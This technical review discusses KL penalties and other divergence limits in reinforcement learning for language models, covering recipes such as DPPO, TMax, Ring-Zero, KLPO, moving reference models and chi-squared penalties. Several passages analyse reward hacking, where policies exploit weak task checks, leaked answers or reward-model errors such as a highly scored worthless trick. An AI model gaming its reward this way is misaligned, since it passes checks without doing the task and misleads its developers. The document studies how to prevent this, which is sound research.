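DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes from 2025 for training reasoning models, have no KL penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed theirs in 2026 "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a recipe for terminal agents, uses PPO's clipped objective without a KL term.

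One argument for these choices is that they save memory and computation. A reference model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and one with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. The software must also run the reference model over every response to get its probabilities.

Another argument for dropping the penalty is that reasoning requires a large change in the policy. A pretrained model rarely works through a problem step by step, so training has to make such text much more common, and the penalty opposes that change. This argument is strong when the coefficient β is 0.05 or more. It is weaker for the many reasoning recipes that set β to 0.001 or less, because values that small changed accuracy very little in the sweeps on maths problems.

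Supporters also argue that a policy has less opportunity to exploit a program that checks answers than a learned reward model, but this depends on the program. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated about 14,600 terminal tasks, each with its own automatic checks, and asked a language model to look for faults. The model judged that 76% of the tasks had checks too weak to test the full result, another 11% leaked the answer, and 8% had no fault. After the researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks, the same training recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of terminal skills, to 65.6%, compared with 59.8% when it was trained on the original tasks.

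A KL penalty isn't necessarily the best response to weak checks, however, because it can suppress rare correct solutions along with the tricks that exploit those checks. Repairing the checks removes the tricks' advantage without restraining anything else.

### Limiting probability changes instead of ratios

PPO and GRPO already limit drift from the sampler by clipping the ratio of the policy's probability to the sampler's, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, although the policy has moved less than 1% of its probability. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the clipping range, although the policy has moved 19%.

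Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), limits an estimate of the divergence between the two distributions instead. The simplest version compares the probabilities of the token that the sampler chose. It blocks the token's update if both of these conditions hold:

- the update would move the token's probability further from the sampler's
- the two probabilities already differ by more than a threshold δ

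The table compares this rule at δ = 0.1 with clipping at 0.2. A positive advantage means the update would raise the token's probability.

| Probability under the sampler | Probability under the policy | Advantage | Clipping | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | Positive | Blocks the update | Allows it |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | Negative | Allows it | Blocks it |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | Positive | Allows it | Allows it |

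In the last row, the update would bring the policy back towards the sampler. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) explains that blocking such an update would serve no purpose, because only movement away from the sampler threatens stability.

DPPO gives rare tokens much more freedom than clipping does. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that a policy often explores new approaches through these tokens. A token's probability can rise from 0.00001 to 0.09, an increase of 9.1 nats in log-probability, without reaching DPPO's threshold. A KL penalty would penalize that token heavily.

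The rule also differs from a penalty in that it can only block an update, not pull the policy back. As with clipping, the policy can still move any distance from the reference model in small steps.

One weakness is that many small changes can each pass the test but add up to a large one. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.51 where the sampler gave it 0.50. No token comes near the threshold, but the whole response is about 400 million times as likely under the policy as under the sampler. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes a threshold that becomes stricter as drift accumulates over the earlier part of the response.

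Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base more stably than GRPO did and gave better results on the 2024 AIME. Lambert describes related rules in the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes, which also discard updates from mismatched tokens.

### TMax, a recipe without a penalty

Ivison and colleagues used DPPO with no penalty (β = 0) to train several Qwen models to complete tasks in a terminal. Responses could have up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls, and the sampler could be at most four steps behind the policy. In early trials, DPPO had been more stable than GRPO.

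With DPPO alone, runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, so the team made three further changes. They computed the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities, at higher numerical precision. They raised the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch size the same. They also made the agents' isolated environments more reliable, which could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training for 1,000. This probably helped because a technical failure can give a good attempt a reward of zero, which trains the policy against correct behaviour.

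The higher precision greatly reduced the largest disagreements between the training and generation software for Qwen 3.5 9B. Qwen 3 8B had none that large even at the lower precision. A recipe that is stable without a penalty on one model may therefore fail on another because of numerical details unrelated to the reward.

With these changes, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. Lambert, a co-author, reports that the penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward. The paper gives no figures for this trade-off, so it's unclear how much the penalty lowered the reward, or whether it would still have done so after the other changes.

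### Ring-Zero, where removing the penalty caused a collapse

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about early training. They trained two pretrained models on maths problems, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion, of which 7.4 billion are active for each token. Neither had earlier training on worked solutions. In the first stage, they added a k3 penalty to the loss, with a β of only 0.0001. They replaced the reference model with a newer copy of the policy every 400 steps.

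To save computation, the penalty was tested only on the smaller model. Without it, the difference between the log-probabilities from the training and generation software kept growing, the policy's entropy collapsed, and the reward crashed. With the penalty, the difference stayed small, the entropy did not collapse, and the reward rose steadily. The results shown are from one run with the penalty and one without.

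The penalty made a surprisingly large difference for such a small coefficient. With k3 in the loss, the push against a newly favoured token can't exceed β, which is 0.0001 here, while a typical advantage is around 1. But when a token has become 10,000 times less likely than it is under the reference model, the penalty pushes its probability back up with a strength of about 1. The penalty may therefore have worked mainly by keeping tokens from becoming extremely unlikely.

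This could also explain its effect on the software gap. When the generation software gives a token a higher probability than the training software does, the token appears in the training text more often than the policy's own probabilities predict. If the reference model also gives the token a much higher probability, k3 strongly raises its probability in the policy. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A run with k1 in the reward would help to check it, because k1 does not raise the probability of abandoned tokens so strongly.

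They also compared three ways of handling the software gap, again on the smaller model. The baseline calculated importance weights from the generation software's probabilities alone. This corrects for the age of the sampler but not for the difference between the two programs' probabilities. Suppose that, with the same parameters, the training software gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the generation software gives it 0.02. The baseline's weight is 1, although the token appears twice as often as it should.

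| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights from the generation software alone | Collapse within about 800 steps |
| The same weights, plus a rule that excludes badly mismatched tokens (IcePop) | Collapse at around step 2,700 |
| Training software's probability divided by the generation software's | Stable throughout |

The last method gives the token in the example a weight of 0.5, which cancels its extra appearances. IcePop removed only the worst cases and left smaller errors in every update. It's unclear from the description of these runs whether they included the KL penalty. If they did, the penalty didn't prevent the first two collapses.

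They later trained their trillion-parameter model without a penalty. After the first stage, they collected the model's shortest correct solutions, removed redundant passages, and trained the original base model to imitate them. This made the responses shorter and greatly reduced the software gap. They then resumed reinforcement learning with β = 0, because they expected a penalty to restrict exploration unnecessarily. They also averaged the loss over each response's tokens, so that long responses no longer had more influence than short ones. In this stage, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 88.1% to 92.5%, and training remained stable.

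### Why the results differ

The largest of these models trained stably without a penalty once it had a better starting point, so scale alone does not explain the failed run. The table compares that run with TMax.

| | Ring-Zero, smaller model | TMax, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained only | Already scored 67.5% on AIME problems |
| Age of the training text | Up to 15 updates within a batch | Up to 4 steps |
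| Limit on drift from the sampler | Importance weight capped at 5, no updates blocked | DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 |
| Length of the main run | 5,200 steps | 500 steps |

In Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues initially split each batch of 512 into groups of 32 and updated the policy after each group, so the last of the 16 updates used text from a policy 15 updates old. Shah and colleagues' runs without a penalty also became unstable when the sampler could lag by about ten updates. In one of their experiments with fresh text, however, the run without a penalty did best.

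The most important difference between Ring-Zero and TMax is probably how they limit drift from the sampler. Ring-Zero uses CISPO, an algorithm that caps a token's importance weight but never blocks its update. The team chose it because a pretrained model gives useful reasoning steps very low probabilities, and ordinary clipping slows the rise of those probabilities. Qi and colleagues criticise CISPO for ignoring the trust region, the area around the sampler in which updates are reliable. The KL penalty was therefore the only term in Ring-Zero that opposed large movements of the policy, whereas TMax had DPPO to do this.

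Ring-Zero's comparison of algorithms supports this account. CISPO learned fastest but was the least stable, GRPO was the slowest and most stable, and DAPO fell between them on both measures. A developer who wants CISPO's speed may therefore need a penalty that would be unnecessary with a more stable algorithm. Running DPPO in Ring-Zero's setting with and without a penalty would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

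A stable result is also weaker evidence when the run is short. The IcePop run appeared stable for more than 2,000 steps before it failed. The two projects' steps differ in size, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but 500 stable steps don't show that a recipe would remain stable for several thousand.

The starting model may matter too. In Ring-Zero, the penalty helped while the policy was learning to reason, and the team could remove it afterwards. Kakkar and colleagues similarly trained a database agent with a penalty that fell to zero after 80 steps. Both policies may have needed the penalty mainly early in training, when they were changing rapidly.

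### Measuring KL from the sampler

A developer can also keep a KL penalty but measure it from the sampler, as Zhang proposes in KL-regularized policy optimisation (KLPO). KLPO penalises KL(π ‖ μ), where μ is the sampler that generated the response, with the probabilities that the generation software actually used. This is the reverse KL with the sampler in place of a separate reference model. KLPO treats delay and software differences alike, because both appear in the log-ratio between π and μ.

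In the main version, the penalty applies to each choice of token. The best policy at that position is

π*(token) ∝ μ(token) · exp(A(token)/β)

where A is the token's advantage under the sampler. Suppose the sampler gives two possible final tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and they earn rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the advantages are +0.8 and −0.2. At β = 1, the best policy gives the first token a probability of 0.40.

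A penalty measured from a fixed reference model with the same probabilities would hold the policy at 0.40 for the rest of training. With KLPO, the policy becomes the next sampler, and the calculation starts again from 0.40. If each round reaches its optimum, the probability rises to 0.65, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over the next four rounds. A penalty measured from the sampler therefore limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it goes. It cannot serve the reference penalty's other purposes, such as keeping text readable or limiting the exploitation of a flawed reward.

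KLPO also avoids the unstable weights that appear when the sampler and the policy differ. At the optimum, every token satisfies

β · log[π(token) / μ(token)] = A(token) − β · KL(μ ‖ π)

In the example, the first token's log-ratio is 0.70, which equals 0.80 − 0.10. KLPO adjusts the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The sampler's probability enters only through a logarithm. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that were each 1% more likely under the policy, the importance weight was about 21,000, but the total log-ratio is only about 10 nats.

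Estimating the advantage in this equation normally requires an extra network. Zhang proves that the final reward of a single response can replace the advantage without changing the average gradient, provided the software subtracts a suitable correction at each position. GRPO needs several responses to each prompt, which uses a lot of compute when one attempt takes minutes.

Calculating the correction exactly requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Drawing one extra token at random per position gives the right gradient on average but adds noise. A simpler approximation uses only the probability of the token already in the response, but it loses the guarantee. The proofs also assume that developers don't discard responses because of their rewards, but TMax discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. Zhang reports no experiments, so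 it is unknown whether KLPO is more stable than clipping or DPPO in practice.

### Staying close to the start without a penalty

A policy trained without a penalty can still stay close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In Lambert's summary, many different policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find ones with a small KL from the original model. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting of earlier skills than supervised fine-tuning did at the same performance on the new task. This fits the paper's finding that forgetting was closely linked to forward KL (R² = 0.96).

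Training on the policy's own responses accounted for the whole difference, and lowering the probability of bad answers had no noticeable effect. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already gives. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, keeping only its correct answers moves it 4.6 nats from where it started. Supervised fine-tuning can require the model to reproduce a solution it would almost never have written, which may take hundreds of nats.

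Lambert cites an example of the same contrast from Chu and colleagues, who trained a model to navigate using directions such as "north" and tested it with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

These findings weaken one argument for the penalty, because developers have less need for a reference model to protect earlier skills if reinforcement learning already preserves most of them. TMax is consistent with this, since its gains extended beyond the kind of task used in training. After training on terminal tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on AIME maths problems rose from 72.2% to 93.3% when it could use a terminal. However, a gain in maths is weak evidence that the model kept unrelated skills such as translation.

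But *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, not training at β = 0 with training at a positive β. The strong link it finds between forgetting and KL could support a penalty, if a long run without one drifts further from the original model. Reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning also depends on the policy learning from its own text. The training text is only partly the policy's own when the sampler is many updates old or runs on different software, as in the recipes where stability is hardest to achieve.

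A small reverse KL also doesn't rule out a collapse, since dropping one of two equally likely answers adds only 0.69 nats. The forward KL is more sensitive to such a loss, and developers can monitor it without adding a penalty. They only need to sample responses from the original model on the training prompts, store their probabilities, and periodically compute the probabilities the current policy assigns to the same responses.

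## Should the reference model stay fixed?

A frozen reference model pulls the policy towards its starting point throughout training, however much the policy has improved. KLPO instead measures the penalty from each new sampler. Between these extremes, a developer can replace the reference every few hundred steps, let it trail slowly behind the policy, or hold it fixed for a short round of updates. Each option lets the policy keep improving for longer but keeps it less close to the original model.

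### How a frozen reference stops progress

Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. At first the reverse-KL penalty has zero gradient, because the policy and the reference model are identical. As the log-odds of a correct answer rise, the penalty cancels a growing share of the reward's gradient.

| Rise in log-odds | Success rate | Share of the reward's push cancelled |
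|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 1 | 23% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 100% |

The policy stops improving when it solves the problem 45% of the time, which is the rate for the optimum π* at this β. But a developer who trusts the reward will want a higher rate.

At β = 0.001 the penalty would hardly limit progress on a single problem, but a long run may still stall. As the policy gets better at the easy problems, more groups contain only correct answers, and in those groups only the penalty affects the update.

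### Replacing the reference at intervals

ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs, periodically copies the policy's current parameters into the reference model. This resets every log-ratio to zero, so the penalty stops opposing the gains the policy has already made. ProRL also clears the optimiser's state, which includes running averages of past gradients, then continues training with the same β. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), ordinary training with verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL dominates the objective, and ProRL addresses this problem.

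*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same procedure and the same problem of shrinking updates. It keeps the penalty to help preserve randomness and stabilise training, and uses resets to avoid the stall. But a recovery after such a reset wouldn't prove that the old reference had caused the stall, since the reset also restarts the optimiser, which could help too. Separating the two effects would take runs that replace only the reference or restart only the optimiser.

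Shah and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference in all their experiments, but they note, citing Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), that regularly resetting it can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson and colleagues train on text from older policies by minimising the squared difference between the log-probabilities that the current policy and π* assign to a response. The formula for π* includes the reference model, so resetting that model changes the target directly.

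### What repeated resets do

If the first round of training converges, the policy is π*, which reweights the reference model by exp(r/β). The second round uses this policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so the two factors combine into exp(2r/β). After n converged rounds, the policy is

πₙ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(n · r(x,y)/β) / Zₙ(x)

where Zₙ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/n has the same optimum. The restraint from the original model therefore fades as 1/n, as it would if the developer lowered β on a schedule.

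The table applies this to the earlier example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, at β = 1.

| Rounds | Common | Good | Excellent | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.15 | 3.67 |
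| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.05 | 4.22 |

After five rounds, the policy matches the optimum for β = 0.2. A developer who logs only the KL from the current reference would never see a value above 0.30 nats, and would see it fall in the last two rounds while the total kept rising.

In practice, rounds usually end before they converge, so the penalty's effective strength falls more slowly than 1/n. Using k3 in the loss changes each round's optimum, because its gradient is that of the forward KL, but repeatedly resetting the reference still raises the odds of higher-reward responses over lower-reward ones without limit.

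Resets can also make accidental losses of variety permanent. In theory, responses with equal rewards keep their original odds after any number of rounds, but in practice chance can shift them. Suppose a policy that began with an even split between two correct answers has drifted to 80% and 20%. A frozen reference pulls it back towards the even split. If the developer resets the reference at that point, the penalty instead holds the policy at 80% and 20%, and any further drift starts from there.

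### A reference that follows the policy

An exponential moving average avoids sudden resets. At each update of the reference, the software mixes a little of the policy's parameters θ into the reference's:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

*EMA Policy Gradient* recommends η = 0.99 with an update every 10 training steps, so the reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy each time. This needs no more memory than a frozen reference, since both require storing one extra model. The reference moves slowly enough to stay partly tied to the starting model in a run of a few hundred steps. The original parameters still have a weight of 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, after 500 steps, and 13% after 2,000 steps.

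A simplified calculation in the paper shows why the policy never has to stop. It assumes that the reward's gradient g stays constant and that the reference moves after every step. Let α be the learning rate, and let λ measure how strongly the model's output responds to a parameter change in a given direction. The gap between policy and reference in that direction settles at

gap = α · g / [(1 − η) + αβλ]

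The reference moves by (1 − η) times this gap at each step. Since the gap is constant, the policy moves at the same speed. Without a penalty, the policy would move by α · g at each step, so the penalty reduces its speed to a fraction (1 − η) / [(1 − η) + αβλ] of that. If αβλ is 0.01 and η is 0.99, this fraction is one half. With a frozen reference, η is 1 and the final speed is zero.

The same calculation gives a limit on the penalty's strength. If αβλ exceeds η in some direction, the policy overshoots the steady gap and oscillates around it, and if αβλ exceeds 1 + η, the oscillations grow.

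### How much the moving average helped

The paper's largest headline gains come from combining the moving reference with its top-k KL estimator, but its search-engine experiment separates their effects. All the runs below trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and β = 0.001.

| Test | Fixed reference, sampled k3 | Moving reference, sampled k3 | Moving reference, top-k forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.1% | 46.8% | 49.3% |
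| HotpotQA | 29.7% | 34.5% | 45.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| Bamboogle | 12.8% | 19.4% | 34.7% |
| Average of all seven tests | 31.2% | 34.8% | 42.3% |

The moving reference accounts for 3.6 points of the 11.1-point improvement. The other 7.5 points came with the change of estimator, but the top-k run in the last column also used half the learning rate, so the estimator may not account for all of them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, moving the reference made almost no difference.

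The paper also compares its method with GRPO on maths, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its method averaged 52.8% over six tests, compared with 50.3% for GRPO, and scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8%. The results section attributes these gains to the moving reference, but the abstract attributes them to both changes together. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was also higher, so this run showed no sign that a moving reference reduces variety.

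In a sweep of η with the top-k estimator, 0.99 performed best, better than a frozen reference. The evidence for a moderate benefit is therefore fairly consistent, but it comes from two small models, and the tables give no margins of error. The paper also reports that some penalty was needed to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters, so it doesn't support removing the penalty.

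### Short rounds and Proximal KL

*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) introduces Proximal KL, which keeps the reference fixed for only a few updates at a time. Each round starts by copying the current policy into the reference, then makes a set number of updates to the policy, 16 in one group of experiments.

Unlike KLPO, Proximal KL keeps the reference separate from the sampler. It measures the penalty against the reference and uses the sampler's probabilities only in a token-level importance weight. Responses in one batch can therefore come from older and newer versions of the policy and still train the policy towards the same target.

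The software subtracts a clipped version of Yao and colleagues' future-KL correction from the advantage of token t:

penalty = β · sum of clip(log-ratio of token s, −ε, ε) for s from t to t + H − 1

The clip limits each log-ratio to ±ε, and H is the number of tokens in the window, including the current one. The recommended starting settings are β = 0.30, ε = 0.05 and a window that runs to the end of the response. Suppose three tokens remain, with log-ratios of 0.02, 0.30 and −0.10. Clipping changes them to 0.02, 0.05 and −0.05, which add up to 0.02, so the penalty is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006. Without clipping it would be 0.066. The model can still learn from a token whose log-ratio is at the limit, because the penalty is a fixed number inside the advantage and the reward still contributes to the update.

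Bai and colleagues prove that with the full window and no clipping, the average update is zero only at the round's optimum, even if older policies generated the text. The proof assumes that the sampler can produce every relevant token and that the policy can adjust each token's odds independently. It does not cover clipping, shorter windows or GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but clipping and shorter windows reduce noise. Late in training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on the 2024 AIME with intermediate windows than with the full window.

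They also show how the penalty can help when problems share parameters. In their example, a policy initially solves one problem half the time and another at most once in 64 attempts. With ordinary gradient training on the expected reward, the policy learns the first problem and completely forgets the second. With repeated rounds, it learns both, because each round raises the log-odds of success on both problems by 1/β. This result requires every round to reach its exact optimum, which 16 updates of a large model are unlikely to do.

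### Tests of Proximal KL

Bai and colleagues compared Proximal KL with GRPO in seven settings where the training text came from older policies. Over eight maths tests, Proximal KL got a larger share of responses right in every setting, by up to 2.58 percentage points. With Qwen3-4B, Proximal KL scored 48.1% and GRPO 47.2% when the policy that produced the text was about 4 versions old, and 48.4% and 46.1% when it was about 16 versions old. The two methods did about equally well when the text was fresh and used for a single update.

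Another experiment updated the sampler only once every 64 steps, on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. At 8 and 32 billion, accuracy fell sharply with plain policy-gradient training and CISPO, while Proximal KL and GRPO remained stable. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates with Proximal KL and about 640 with GRPO. But GRPO's clipping used a reference that stayed fixed for 32 updates, twice as long as in Proximal KL, which may have slowed it.

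The researchers adjusted Proximal KL's settings by hand after looking at early results, though they also tried several learning rates and two clipping widths for GRPO. More importantly, neither method had a penalty measured from the initial model. The experiments show that a short-round penalty can replace clipping as a limit on drift, but they don't compare a moving reference with a frozen one.

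### The cost of letting the reference move

Like KLPO's penalty, a moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the original model. Suppose a reward model gives ordinary answers 0.9 and a worthless trick 1, the original model uses the trick once in a million responses, and β is 0.1. With a frozen reference, the optimal policy uses the trick about 2.7 times in a million. If the reference is instead reset to the current policy each time training converges, every round multiplies the trick's odds by about 2.7. The policy uses the trick 2% of the time after 10 rounds, more than half the time after 14, and almost always after 20.

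No single round has a KL above about 0.12 nats, but the policy ends 13.8 nats from the original model. In practice, the policy would have to sample the trick before learning it, so the drift might start much later or not at all. Once the trick is common, though, resetting the reference makes the trick harder to train away, because the new reference also uses it and the penalty then discourages dropping it.

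*Scaling Up RL* lists protection against overfitting to spurious rewards among the penalty's benefits, but each reset of the reference model removes some of that protection. The same trade-off applies to over-optimisation of a learned reward, where quality can peak at a certain KL from the original model. Over a series of small steps, the model can pass that peak without anything unusual appearing in the logs.

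Bai and colleagues explicitly accept this drawback. They describe their penalty as limiting each update while letting the model move away from the initial model over many updates, and they train on maths answers that a program can check. ProRL also trains with verifiable rewards, and Ring-Zero reset its reference every 400 steps while its models were learning to reason. For these projects, a large departure from the starting model is part of the aim, and a model is unlikely to reach a correct answer by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

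The case for moving the reference is weaker when the reward is learned. Bartoldson and colleagues rely on keeping the policy close to the initial model in this setting, to limit how much it exploits the reward model's errors. Some developers have moved the reference here too. *EMA Policy Gradient* cites two earlier alignment methods, TR-DPO and WARP, that use a moving average as the reference.

A developer could also use two penalties, one from the recent reference with coefficient β and a weaker one from the original model with coefficient β₀. Over repeated rounds, the policy converges to the optimum it would reach with the β₀ penalty alone, so the first penalty limits how fast the policy moves and the second limits how far it ends up from the original model. In the example with the trick, β₀ = 0.01 would hold the trick at about 2% of responses. The developer would need memory for a second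 frozen model and would have to choose another coefficient.

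## Would another measure of departure work better than KL?

Moving the reference model changes the point from which the penalty measures departure. A developer can instead keep the reference model and change the measure. Every penalty in this section depends on the ratio

ρ(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The measures differ mainly in how strongly they oppose a large increase in the probability of a rare response.

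### Four penalties and their optimal policies

The forward KL averages log(1/ρ) over the reference model's responses. The chi-squared divergence averages (ρ − 1)² over the same responses. This equals the average of ρover the policy's responses, minus 1. A cap requires ρ ≤ c for every response.

To find the optimum under a chi-squared penalty, suppose the objective is the expected reward minus (β/2) · χ². Adding a little probability to response y raises the expected reward at a rate of r(y) and the penalty at a rate of β · (ρ(y) − 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same number λ for every response with nonzero probability, because otherwise the policy could improve by moving probability from one response to another. Solving r − β · (ρ − 1) = λ gives ρ = 1 + (r − λ)/β. A response gets zero probability if this value is negative. The same argument gives the forward-KL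 optimum, which Tang and Munos also state.

| Penalty | ρ at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(r/β) / Z |
| Forward KL | β / (λ − r) |
| Chi-squared | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative |
| Cap | c for the highest rewards, 0 for the lowest |

In each row, λ or Z is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio grows exponentially with the reward under reverse KL, but only linearly under chi-squared.

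Forward KL instead limits how far a response's probability can fall. Its λ equals β plus the policy's average reward, so with rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability. At β = 0.1 that is 9%, whereas under reverse KL a response can fall to 0.005% of its reference probability. But forward KL does little to stop a rare response from becoming common, because ρ can be very large when r is close to λ.

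In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model gives the common, good and excellent responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Values of β aren't comparable across penalties, so the table shows each penalty at a setting that gives an average reward of 1.

| Penalty | Setting | Common | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | β = 1.02 | 0.455 | 0.090 | 0.455 |
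| Reverse KL | β = 0.44 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| Chi-squared | β = 0.13 | 0.153 | 0.695 | 0.153 |
| Cap | c = 9.1 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.091 |

If the rewards are right, the four policies are equally good. But suppose the excellent response is actually worthless and the reward model scores it highly by mistake. The true average reward is then the probability of the good response, which is 0.09 for both the reference model and the forward KL policy, 0.32 under reverse KL, 0.69 under chi-squared and 0.82 under the cap. The last two policies get most of their reward from a response that the reference model gives fairly often, and a reward model has had more training data on such responses.

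The tradeoff is that they eliminate ordinary responses sooner. Under chi-squared, the common response disappears completely once β falls to 0.11, and under the cap it disappears at c = 10.

### What happens to very rare responses

Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed rewards relied on a policy that moves 1% of its probability onto responses with a total reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The policy's reverse KL is about 0.36 nats and its forward KL is only 0.01 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻¹⁸, or 10¹⁴. A cap c on the ratio of policy probability to reference probability forbids this policy unless c is at least 10¹⁶.

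Chi-squared also limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the proxy reward. Let e(y) be the error on response y, and s its standard deviation over the reference model's responses. Then

average of e over π − average of e over π_ref ≤ s · √χ²

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The left side equals the average of (ρ − 1) · (e − ē) over the reference model's responses, where ē is the average error there. The average of a product is at most the product of its factors' root-mean-square values, which here are √χ² and s.

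The bound requires the error to have finite variance. In the earlier example, the probability of a proxy reward above t was t⁻³, which gives a variance of 0.75. Any policy that raises the mean reward by 10,000 therefore has a chi-squared divergence of at least 130 million from the reference model.

With a tail of t⁻¹·⁵, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the protection from a chi-squared penalty fails. Moving a fraction 10,000/t of the responses to values above t raises the mean by about 10,000, but the chi-squared divergence is only about 10⁸/√t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. A chi-squared penalty therefore works with much heavier tails than a KL penalty does, but not with all of them.

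### From correlation to a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this inequality into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation κ on the behaviour of the reference policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If both gains are in standard deviations, then

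true gain ≥ (1/κ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − κ²) · χ²)]

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, then bounds the gain from the remainder using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With κ = 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375.

For a single prompt, if no response's probability is cut to zero, the linear formula raises the true reward by exactly its covariance with the proxy on the reference model's responses, divided by β. In the example with the trick, the covariance is 0.080 and β is 0.132, so the true reward rises by 0.60, from 0.09 to 0.69. Training on a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward therefore helps, even if the proxy is badly wrong about some rare responses.

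The guarantee suggests a penalty of σ · √(1 − κ²) · √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and κ is its correlation with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that this penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation is weak. But estimating κ requires some measurements of the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but in a long task small changes in each action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose left the healthy range. Nobody can compute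 occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and derive the penalty from its output.

The table shows true rewards, where higher is better, as medians over five seeds. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
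| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Comparing states as well as actions usually helped more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the language model experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, chi-squared's advantage over KL was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Each result also uses the penalty coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a developer would not normally know.

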